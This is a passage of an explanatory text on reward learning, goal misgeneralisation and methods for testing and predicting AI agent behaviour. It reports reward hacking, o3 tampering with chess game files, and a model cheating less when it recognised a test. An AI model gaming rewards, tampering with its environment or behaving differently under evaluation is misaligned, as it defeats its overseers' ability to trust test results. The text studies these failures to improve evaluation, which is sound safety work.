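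Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, the current reward led to a crash on a road with only two other cars. In others, the car narrowly missed another vehicle without doing anything the researchers counted as a violation, so a search for violations alone would not have found these environments.

The search takes a lot of computation because the program has to plan a drive for every combination of candidate reward and candidate environment. With 1,000 of one and 100 of the other, that is 100,000 plans per round. The search also covers only the environments in the simulator. He and Dragan warn that a robot may still fail in unexpected ways if the real environments are very different from those.

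Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe a DeepMind method that asks people about behaviour before any agent tries it. A program uses a model of the environment to invent short runs, and a person gives a reward to each step. A neural network learns to predict these rewards. The program invents four kinds of run:

- runs on which several copies of the network disagree
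- runs with the highest predicted reward, which may expose reward hacking
- runs with the lowest predicted reward, which may show unsafe situations
- runs unlike any that the person has rated

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training it started in the lower left corner, near the goal, so ordinary exploration rarely reached the trap near the upper right corner. In the test it started in the upper right corner. With enough answers about invented runs, the agent avoided the trap completely, while agents trained with earlier methods kept entering it. The method also did better than the alternatives in a car-racing game.

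Simulated users gave all the answers in these experiments, and the environments were simple. The method depends on a good model of the environment, which is hard to build for a realistic visual world. If the model leaves out lava, the program can't ask about it.

### Repairing a written reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* drops the assumption that the written reward works well in the training environment. It keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction:

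repaired reward = written reward + correction

The correction to the written reward starts at zero. The program trains an agent on the current reward, and a person then compares the agent's runs with runs from a reference policy, such as an earlier controller or an imitation of human drivers. The reference policy need not be very good, as long as it behaves differently from the agent. A neural network learns a correction that fits these comparisons, and the program trains a new agent on the corrected reward.

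Many corrections would fit the same answers. On the slip road, for example, a person would prefer the run in which the car merges to the one in which it stops. A program could match that answer by raising the reward for merging or by lowering the reward for stopping. The method favours lowering the reward for the worse run, because most reward hacking comes from giving too much reward to bad behaviour. It also discourages changes to runs that the written reward already ranks correctly. Both biases weaken over the rounds, so the correction can still become accurate when the written reward has a different kind of fault.

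The team tested the method on traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks like those of Pan and colleagues, and on a grid world where an agent has to water tomatoes but can earn reward by making them look watered without watering them. After two corrections, the method did better than every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, in three of the tasks. In the traffic task, it did about as well as learning from scratch.

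Each round used 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. Asking experts to make so many would have cost too much, so a program generated the answers from the true reward, with some random errors. In the insulin task, agents that trained for much longer on the repaired reward eventually got worse, so the repair had not removed every fault.

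### Learning the whole reward from comparisons

A designer can also skip the formula entirely. In the method of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a person watches pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward for each step that makes these choices likely. If the network's rewards add up to R₁ for one clip and R₂ for the other, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with probability

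e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

The predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 73 percent when its learned reward, R₁, is 1 higher than the second clip's, and 95 percent when it is 3 higher. The agent trains on the learned reward while the person keeps comparing clips of its latest behavior.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this with a reward the researchers wrote by hand in two hours. That reward multiplied the robot's backward rotation by a factor that depended on its height and two other measurements. It also produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one. The result covers one task, and the researchers made the comparisons and judged the backflips themselves.

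On eight standard simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. Even with 5,500 human comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the driving game Enduro, training on human comparisons worked better than training on the game's own score. An untrained agent rarely overtakes another car by chance, but people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, which worked as reward shaping.

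A learned reward also needs a form that can express the goal. *Preference Transformer* (2023) trained the same one-legged robot to do two backflips in each jump. A reward that depended only on the current step failed because it could not count rotations. A network that took earlier steps into account learned the task from 300 comparisons.

### How learned rewards fail

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The early clips showed agents that had barely begun training, so they provided little information about how skilled players win from which to learn a reward. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped prevent this.

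More comparisons do not help when people consistently prefer the wrong thing. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the people comparing summaries tended to choose longer ones, and the models ended up writing summaries of the maximum permitted length. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

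Training harder on a learned reward can make the results worse, as it can with a hand-written one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which training on an imperfect reward model eventually lowered the score given by a better model. Retraining the reward model on new human judgements slows this decline, but each round helps less than the one before, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey of reward hacking.

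Even perfect answers don't solve the problem from the lava example, because different rewards can fit the same training situations. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained neural networks to copy the true reward directly, so human error played no part. In one grid world, an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which it then hid from view by standing on it. The network learned to output about 0 when a goal square was visible and about 1 when none was, which matched the true reward every time in the training environment. For the Atari game Seaquest, another network relied mainly on the score shown on the screen.

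These rewards did not always cause bad behaviour. When Michaud and colleagues added a second goal to the grid world, the network's rewards became badly wrong, yet an agent trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. But they point out that if the grid world contained an object that removed all the goals, the learned reward would lead the agent straight to it.

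## Testing an agent in situations it has not seen

A correct reward function determines what an agent should do in a new situation, but the trained agent may not do it. Engineers therefore run the agent in situations it did not see in training and measure how well it does.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues pointed out in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that researchers usually trained and tested agents in the same environments, even though an agent that had mastered ten levels of a video game often failed badly on the eleventh.

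### Separate levels for training and testing

The team, from OpenAI, built a game called CoinRun to measure the problem. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. The player's character starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching any obstacles, some of which move. Only the coin gives a reward. The test has three steps:

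1. Generate a set of levels and train the agent on those alone.
2. Stop the learning and run the agent on newly generated levels.
3. Subtract the test score from the training score. The difference is the generalisation gap.

The team trained a simple neural network and a deeper one on training sets of different sizes, for the same number of steps each time. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents solved.

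| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 500 training levels, the simple network scored 27 points higher on those levels than on new ones, probably because it had partly memorised the training levels. Memorising gets harder as the number of levels grows, which would explain why its training score fell while its score on new levels rose. The deeper network needed about 4,000 training levels to bring the gap below 2 points.

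The number of levels needed depends on the game. In a maze game from the same study, agents trained on 16,000 mazes still had a gap of 12 points, which fell below 1 point only with 64,000 mazes. The training method also matters. In CoinRun, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training improved its results on new levels more than the standard remedies for memorising did.

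A year later, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method to 16 games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the Procgen benchmark. They found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. They recommended training on 500 levels as a standard test, because agents begin to cope with new levels at roughly that number. They also warned that a small gap can be misleading, since in some of the games it was small only because the agents did poorly on the training levels too.

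In another experiment, the agents played the levels in a fixed order, as in an ordinary video game, and became competent at the first several levels of most games. When the team shuffled the order, the agents' scores collapsed, which showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

Agents trained on unlimited levels had nearly solved CoinRun by 2018, so the game is no longer much use for measuring progress. Generalisation is still a problem elsewhere. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, names poor performance in environments unlike the training ones as the main difficulty in applying reinforcement learning to the real world. Several later studies have used CoinRun and similar games to investigate what goal an agent has learned, which the generalisation gap does not measure.

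### The coin that moved

In CoinRun, the coin was at the far end of every level, including the test levels. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 such levels, far more than Cobbe's team had needed to close the gap between training and test performance. They then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran to the end of the level and collected the coin only when it happened to run into it.

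Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.1 percent of them. To check whether the agent had learned the task but did it badly, they wrote a trivial program that kept moving right and sometimes jumped, regardless of where the coin was. This program got the coin in 55.5 percent of levels. The trained agent's advantage of 3.6 percentage points could easily come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind it.

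Shah and colleagues also checked this by making the coin invisible. Their agent earned almost the same reward as before, so seeing the coin had made almost no difference to its success. Both checks take little effort, and testers can use them for other tasks. If a program that cannot be pursuing the goal scores nearly as well as the agent, the agent's score is poor evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal.

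Even "reach the end of the level" only roughly described what the agent had learned. Koch's team used a training method in which a second part of the network, called the critic, estimates how much reward the agent can still expect. These estimates were highest at the end wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the team made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. If it had been heading for the wall, it should have stopped there or come back.

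### Following the wrong guide

The moved coin is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. Koch and colleagues at first called this an objective robustness failure. Missing a coin does little harm, but an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that stops working.

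Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that changed every episode. The agent received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one, and it could observe the rewards it had received. In training, a second character controlled by a program often visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow this guide and to remember the order after the guide left.

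In the test, the researchers replaced the guide with one that always went in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and collected one penalty after another, although it could have noticed the penalties and started exploring. Because it followed so well, it scored far below the 0 or 1 that an agent doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored.

When the researchers also turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is an ordinary loss of ability. Losing ability and pursuing the wrong goal call for different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans ahead using a learned model of how the world works and a learned model of what is rewarding. A better model of the world will probably prevent breakdowns, but if the model of what is rewarding is wrong, the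 agent will only plan more competently for the wrong goal.

These cases prove that goal misgeneralisation happens, but not that it is common. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it. The agent that followed the wrong guide is stronger evidence, because another team had trained it for a different purpose.

### Why training could not settle the goal

Two designers could train agents on the same CoinRun levels, with the same learning algorithm and the same random numbers, but reward different things. One rewards the agent for touching the coin, and the other rewards it for reaching the end of the level. Because the coin is always at the end during training, both agents earn the same rewards at the same moments. Training therefore adjusts them in the same way and produces identical agents. When the coin is moved elsewhere, both agents do what only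 one of the designers wanted.

More levels of the same kind would not help, because they would also reward both goals equally. What the agent learns then depends on the network, the learning algorithm and chance, such as the random numbers the network starts with. Koch and colleagues expect agents to be more likely to learn an unintended goal if it is simpler than the intended one or they can make progress on it more often.

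They also trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. Nothing in its training made colour more important than shape, but it almost always went to the star, which is the wrong choice if the designer wanted it to find gems.

The missing information can be as little as one choice between two images. Armstrong and colleagues used a program that compared unlabelled images from levels where the coin had been moved with images from training, and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand side and one for getting the coin. A person chose between them by looking at an image representing each. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7 percent of levels, compared with 65.4 percent for an agent that pursued the average of the two rewards without any human choice. The program belongs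 to Aligned AI, where some of the team worked, and they tried it only on this game. It also needed images from the new kind of level, so someone had to know that the coin might move.

### How many exceptions are enough

A designer who suspects that the coin might move can include a few levels in training where it does. Koch and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels cut the rate at which the agent ran past it to roughly a third, and higher shares, up to 11 percent, reduced it further. In Shah's version of the experiment, scattering the coin over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find it anywhere.

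Other tasks need a larger share of varied training examples. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese unless at least about 10 percent of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere else. A task with keys and chests also needed about 10 percent of its training mazes to be varied. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, it was enough to place it away from the dish in 1 percent of the mazes.

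The same paper explains why a few exceptions may have no effect. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the two goals conflict in a share α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can lose at most α of its average return. Training rarely finds a perfect policy. If it stops within ε of the best return, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at an agent with the wrong goal. The deeper network in CoinRun failed on about 2 percent of its levels even with unlimited training levels. If an agent ignored every moved coin and lost a further 1 percent as a result, the loss would be easy to overlook.

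Shah and colleagues describe an agent that failed in a situation its training data had included, but only rarely. The agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which gave no reward but destroyed any monster that ran into the agent. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In tests of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters early on but kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem, because they had spent more time in a world without monsters.

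### What a test without failures supports

Suppose an agent goes through 300 independent trials, drawn at random from the situations in which people will use it, and never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

An agent that fails more than about 1 percent of the time has less than a 5 percent chance of completing 300 independent trials without a failure. When an agent has no failures in 300 trials, statisticians call 1 percent the upper limit on its failure rate at 95 percent confidence. For other numbers of trials without a failure, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

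| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 percent | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1 percent | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001 percent | 1 |

The true failure rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero, but the test cannot show this. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million uses, a tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure. That may be feasible in a fast simulator, but it is hardly feasible with a real car.

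The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 runs on each of ten levels, and the agent does the same thing every time it meets a level. The tester then has ten results instead of 300, and the upper limit is 26 percent.

Retesting after every repair also weakens the result. An agent that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 trials. If a team retrains it 20 times without improving it and gives each version a new test, the chance that at least one version passes is about 63 percent. If the team keeps only the version that passed, it should test that version once more on fresh situations.

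The assumption most likely to fail is that use will resemble the test. A million runs without a failure in ordinary CoinRun levels would not show how the agent behaves in levels where the coin has moved. If only 1 percent of uses are of a kind that the test did not cover, and the agent fails in all of them, the limit after 300 trials without a failure rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent, or 20,000 failures in a million uses. More trials of the old kind cannot reduce the part of the risk that comes from the new kind.

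### Looking for failures on purpose

Most random trials test an agent in situations that it handles well. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) points out that such trials can miss failures entirely, and proposes choosing situations where the agent is likely to fail, then correcting the estimated failure rate for that choice.

Suppose that one drive in 1,000 involves a lorry cutting in on a wet road, and that a self-driving car crashes in 2 percent of those drives and in no others. Its overall crash rate is 0.001 × 0.02, or one in 50,000. A test of 300 random drives has less than a 1 percent chance of including a crash. If all 300 drives involve a lorry cutting in on a wet road, about six will end in a crash. Multiplying the crash rate in these drives by 0.001, their share of normal driving, gives the correct overall rate.

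When an agent rarely fails, testers have few examples to show which situations cause failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* uses weaker agents, which fail more often. A program learns which situations make them fail, then tests the final agent in those situations. The program can also learn from runs recorded during the final agent's own training. In tests with a simulated humanoid and a simulated car, the method found failures and estimated failure rates orders of magnitude faster than random testing, taking minutes to hours instead of days.

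The search depends on the final agent failing in roughly the same situations as the weaker ones. That is plausible for falls and crashes, but less so for behaviour that appears only in capable agents. In the merging task, for example, the mistakes of small networks would not have indicated that larger ones would park on the slip road. Finding no failures is therefore weaker evidence than finding some. Correcting for how the search chooses situations also requires a good estimate of how common each kind is in use, and the search must give every kind some chance of being tested.

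Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a similar search to choose training levels, favouring those with high regret, where the agent's return falls far short of the best possible. If the mouse runs to the corner while the cheese is elsewhere, its return is 0 when it could have been 1, so the search keeps selecting that maze for training. When only 1 percent of the original mazes had the cheese away from the corner, every version of this method taught the mouse to find the cheese, while ordinary training failed.

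In theory, an agent that comes within ε of the best possible result against such a program is also within ε of the best return in any mixture of those levels, so it cannot be pursuing a seriously wrong goal there. In practice, this guarantee falls short because the program has to estimate the best possible return. In the task with keys and chests, one version estimated this as the highest return the agent had achieved on a level. The agent rarely did well by chance on the unusual levels, so the estimate was too low and the program passed over the levels that mattered. This version did worse than ordinary training.

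The method also needs levels in which the goals conflict. If the supply contains none, the program can get them only by editing other levels. The reward has to be correct in those unusual levels too, where a designer who never thought of lava would have got it wrong.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, so a tester can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is without waiting for it to appear. If an answer consists of three pieces of text, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.001 in turn, the whole answer has a probability of one in a million.

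*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how risks grow with the scale of use. It uses each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query leads to the unwanted behaviour. This probability is tiny for most queries, but a model that answers many millions of them will receive some unusual ones, and these can account for much of the risk. The method measures how the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of queries and extrapolates the trend.

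For example, suppose a tester finds these values in the first three rows:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 million (forecast) | 1 in 100 |

If the tester had read only one answer to each of the 10,000 queries, they would almost certainly have found nothing wrong. But the trend suggests that among 10 million queries, at least one would produce the behaviour about once in every 100 attempts. A user who found that query could repeat it until the behaviour appeared.

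The paper fits the highest values with distributions from extreme-value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood. The forecasts depend on the assumption that the trend continues. The paper lists ways to make them more reliable: testing how well each distribution fits, checking whether the test queries include enough extreme cases, and adding estimates of uncertainty. It also suggests repeating the forecast while people are using the model. Developers could then use the highest elicitation probability so far to judge how close the model is to the unwanted behaviour and estimate how much longer they can keep it running at low risk.

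Deliberately searching for dangerous queries can find ones that no trend would point to, but it doesn't show how likely users are to send them. A forecast estimates the risk from ordinary queries but may miss a dangerous one that only a determined attacker would write. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* recommends weighing the two methods against each other when deciding whether to release a model, since they rest on different assumptions about untested queries.

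### Whether tests of language models resemble use

In CoinRun, a tester can say exactly how the test levels differ from the training levels. This is harder with a language-model agent, because users can type any instruction and small differences in wording can change what the agent does.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, devised a test that asks an agent to beat a chess program that is too strong for it. The agent has access to the files that run the game. In a 2025 rerun of the test, OpenAI's model o3 tried to tamper with the game in 72 percent of runs. The next table shows how often it did so when the testers added one sentence to the instructions.

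| Added sentence | Runs with attempted tampering |
|---|---|
| None | 72 percent |
| A request to win at all costs | 76 percent |
| A request not to modify the board | 25 percent |
| A request not to manipulate the environment | 16 percent |
| A request not to cheat | 12 percent |

The last three sentences forbid much the same thing, but the rate under one is twice the rate under another. The best wording in one test also does not carry over to the next, since asking a model not to cheat made no difference in METR's test.

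If a tester runs 300 trials with one set of instructions and without a failure, the 1 percent limit on the failure rate applies only to those instructions. To estimate a limit for general use, the tester has to treat the wording as part of the situation and draw it at random from the ways people actually ask.

A model may also respond to signs that it is being tested. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of ordinary runs but in only 7 percent of runs it recognised as tests. If a model with those rates recognised 80 percent of the tasks in an evaluation as tests, the evaluation would give a cheating rate of 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 34, or about 12 percent, while the rate in real use would be 34 percent. Running more trials would make the 12 percent estimate more precise but no closer to 34 percent.

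A test may contain exactly the right tasks and still give the wrong answer, because the model can tell from their presentation that it is being tested. This differs from the moved coin, where the test lacked a kind of situation that came up later, and a tester who thought of it could have added it. Adding a sentence about testing, as peralice did, is a useful check. If the rate changes a lot, a low score on tests that look artificial is weak evidence of how the model will behave in use. If it hardly changes, the model might still react to other signs of a test.

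Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests that they collect queries from earlier use or run a small trial with real users, in the hope that past queries are representative of future ones for many kinds of risk. Such queries are naturally worded and include requests that no tester would have invented. They also show how often each kind of request occurs, which both the forecast and the correction for deliberate search require.

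Past use doesn't cover everything a new model will face, because people ask a more capable model to do things they never asked of the old one, and the new model may have tools the old one lacked. Long conversations are also difficult to replay. If the new model gives a different first answer, the user's recorded second message may no longer make sense, so the tester has to stop there or have another model play the user. For an agent that edits files or sends messages, the tester also needs a copy of the system the agent worked in, and any detail missing from the copy may reveal that the task is a test.

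## Predicting behaviour without running the agent there

A tester who cannot build a realistic copy of a situation may still be able to predict what an agent will do in it. A structured method would base the prediction on existing information, such as the agent's training history, the trained network or the results of earlier agents.

Some methods predict success, meaning the agent's score or its chance of completing a task. Others predict conduct, such as which of two objects the agent will go to or whether it will cheat. Predicting one correctly doesn't always tell you the other. For example, one CoinRun agent that ignored the moved coin still got it in 59 percent of levels. A designer who had predicted that number exactly could not have told from it that the agent was heading for the end of the level.

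### Predicting goals from training history

Brown and Young call their method for predicting behaviour latent policy gradients. To develop it, they trained 298 agents in 8-by-8 mazes. Agents earned 1 point for reaching the goal object, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for every other step. The goals came in three colours and four shapes. All the agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and some then trained on a second goal for another 3 million. For 190 of the agents, training also included a distractor, an object that earned them nothing.

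The tests used 24 objects, including some in a colour or shape that had never been a training goal. Brown and Young ran every agent in 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs of objects, about 8.2 million runs in all. They counted how often each agent reached each object first and how often it ran out of time.

They first checked whether the agents had consistent preferences, since nothing in training required it. For each agent, they used three-quarters of the pairs to give every object a score, like a chess player's rating, and then used the scores to predict the agent's choices in the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7 percent of these pairs. This shows that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C usually prefers A to C. It doesn't measure the accuracy of the method, because calculating it requires running that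 same agent on most of the test pairs.

Shape usually affected the preferences more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. Whether shape or colour matters more probably depends on the network and the game, because the agent that Koch and colleagues trained to find a yellow gem chose by colour and ignored shape.

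### How the method simulates training

The model gives each colour and each shape a value, and an object is worth the sum of its two values. Reaching neither object counts as an option worth 0. If objects a and b are worth V(a) and V(b), the predicted chance that the agent reaches a first is

e^V(a) / (e^V(a) + e^V(b) + 1)

Training on a goal moves that goal's value to a target. If every feature is equally salient and has no effect on the others, the two features of the goal share the change equally:

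new feature value = old feature value + (target − current value of the goal) / 2

The general rule, for a stage without a distractor that runs until learning stops, is

new w = w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw) / |Sᵀφ|²] × Sᵀφ

φ marks the features of the goal, w is a list of ten hidden variables and 1/τ is the target. The matrix S determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature, and how much training on one feature changes the value of another. S has 55 adjustable entries, which together with τ and a starting value for w make 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Each agent's own network has 4.8 million parameters.

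Suppose all features are equally salient, all values start at zero and the target is 4. An agent trains on a red cross and then on a black cross.

| Stage | Red | Black | Cross | Red cross is worth | Black cross is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on the red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| After training on the black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

At the start of the second stage, the black cross is already worth 2 because of its shape. Training has to add only another 2, split equally between black and cross. The increase for cross also raises the value of the red cross, to 5. When offered both objects, the agent goes to the red cross, the older goal, in e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁴), or about 73 percent, of the runs in which it reaches either.

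An agent trained only on the black cross would give black a value of 2, so the earlier training has halved what this agent learns about black. Brown and Young found this pattern in the real agents. When two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more in the second stage, and it learned to value the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that already expects food when it sees a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

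The example is idealised. In the model fitted to all the agents, the target is about 1.4. That difference alone would lower the 73 percent to 59 percent. The features also differ in strength, with cross about twice as strong as red and more than five times as strong as black.

### How well the predictions did

Brown and Young measured the difference between the predicted and observed frequencies with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. The first column of results shows how well the model predicted agents with training histories that they had held back. The other two show how well it predicted the effects of a kind of training that was missing from the data used to fit it.

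| Prediction based on | Held-back training histories | Two goals in sequence, after fitting on single goals | Training with distractors, after fitting without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| The same model, ignoring the order of the goals | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| The same model, using only the last goal | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chances for all three outcomes | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

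The method did best in every column, including the two with unfamiliar kinds of training. Most of its advantage comes from remembering the earlier goal. Knowing which goal came first adds little, although the order clearly affected some agents.

For 87.7 percent of pairs in the data used to fit the model, it correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. The figure was 79.0 percent when Brown and Young left out the runs that reached neither object. For the version that used only the last goal, the figures were 77.3 and 71.7 percent. Reusing the data probably did not inflate these accuracies much, since the divergence was almost the same for held-back histories as for the full set.

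All of these tests used new agents but no new situations, because the 57 parameters came from other agents' choices between the same 276 pairs of objects. The method can therefore predict what a new agent will do in a kind of situation where someone has already observed similar agents. It has not been shown to work for an object with a feature that no agent has met, and it's hard to see how it could, because nothing would determine the entries of S for that feature.

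Brown and Young list other limits. They used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one game, with at most two stages of training and a single run for each training history. They also assumed that the values of features add up, which may not hold for more complicated goals. A person also has to supply the list of features. To predict what happens when the coin moves in CoinRun, someone would have had to list "far right" as a possible goal as well as "coin". A designer who thought of that could have moved the coin during training.

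### Reading the trained network

A predictor can use the trained network instead of the training history. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin and Elbers (2025) tried to predict an agent's average reward in new environments from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained 3,000 CoinRun agents on 20 levels each and measured the agents' rewards on 500 new levels. They also trained agents on one simple grid maze each and tested them on 1,000 others.

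The first predictor treats a network's weights like the pixels of an image and looks for patterns. The second receives only summary statistics for each layer, such as the variance and the largest and smallest weights. In the grid mazes, the correlation between predicted and actual rewards was 0.94 for the first predictor and 0.89 for the second. In CoinRun, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.57, so even the better predictor accounted for only about a third of the variation in reward between agents (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

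Even a perfect predictor of this kind would predict only whether an agent succeeds. As long as the coin stays at the far right, an agent that looks for coins and one that runs to the right earn the same reward on new levels, so they would get the same prediction.

Moulin and Elbers then rewarded agents during training for having weights with a high predicted score. In a comparison of 30 agents trained each way, the new method gave better average results in unseen environments. But training on the predicted score makes it a proxy, so a developer who does this should no longer use it as an independent check.

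Interpretability researchers look inside a network for the parts that produce a particular behaviour. This could in principle reveal how an agent behaves as well as whether it succeeds. Brown and Young cite a 2023 study by Mini and colleagues, who found circuits that act like motivations inside an agent that looks for cheese in mazes. Finding such a circuit is evidence that the agent has a certain goal. To predict the agent's behaviour, researchers would also have to estimate how often it will pursue that goal over a conflicting one in a given maze, and then test the estimate.

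Internal evidence can also point to the wrong goal. The critic's estimates made Koch and colleagues' CoinRun agent seem to be aiming for a wall, but the agent ran straight through it.

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) describes a simpler way to use internal states. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on a language model's internal state after it has read a prompt but before it has written anything. Probes can predict whether the model will decline to answer or break a required format, but not whether it will get a multiple-choice question wrong, because that depends on facts outside the model. Since the model has to read the actual prompt first, developers can use a probe to detect trouble just before the model responds, but not to find out months ahead which prompts will cause it.

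### Turning an agent's behaviour into rules

A designer who could summarise a policy in a few readable rules could use them to predict what the agent would do in a new situation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to extract such rules. A person first chooses the terms for describing a situation, such as the direction and distance of the nearest shelf. A program then searches for the shortest set of rules that accounts for the agent's actions in recorded runs.

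In one experiment, two simulated robots had to fetch requested shelves in a warehouse. One extracted rule was that a robot goes forward when it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one square to the north. Anyone can read this rule as a prediction of how the robot will behave.

To see how well the rules matched the robots' behaviour, the team calculated an activation rate for each action, which is how often the rules called for the action when a robot took it. In the warehouse where the robots trained, the overall rate rose from about 8 percent early in training to a peak of almost 30 percent, so the rules missed most of what the robots did.

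The team then applied the rules from the end of training to runs in other warehouses. The rates for individual actions generally fell, especially in larger warehouses with more shelves. The rules for picking up a shelf held up best. In a second game, where two agents guard a location against a third, changing the distance between landmarks affected the rates less.

Even a high activation rate would not guarantee good predictions. Suppose a robot picks up a shelf at 10 of 100 steps, and a rule calls for picking one up at 60 of them, including 9 of the 10. The activation rate is 90 percent, but someone who used the rule to predict when the robot would pick up a shelf would be right only 9 times out of 60. A rule that called for picking up a shelf at every step would have an activation rate of 100 percent. Testing rules as predictions therefore also requires counting how often they call for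 an action that the agent does not take.

The choice of terms also limits the rules, because no rule can refer to lava if the description of a situation leaves it out. However, the rules kept changing after the robots' average return had levelled off, which suggests that they captured changes in behaviour that did not show up in the return.

### Predicting whether a language model will succeed

Researchers have made more progress in predicting success for language models. An average benchmark score helps little here, because a model that gets 80 percent of mathematics problems right may fail an easy one and solve a hard one. *PredictaBoard* (2025) tests programs called assessors, which predict whether a model will answer a given question correctly. An anticipative assessor predicts this before the model receives the question and without access to the model's internal states. The benchmark's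 starting set pairs each of 41 language models with 12 simple assessors, for 492 pairs.

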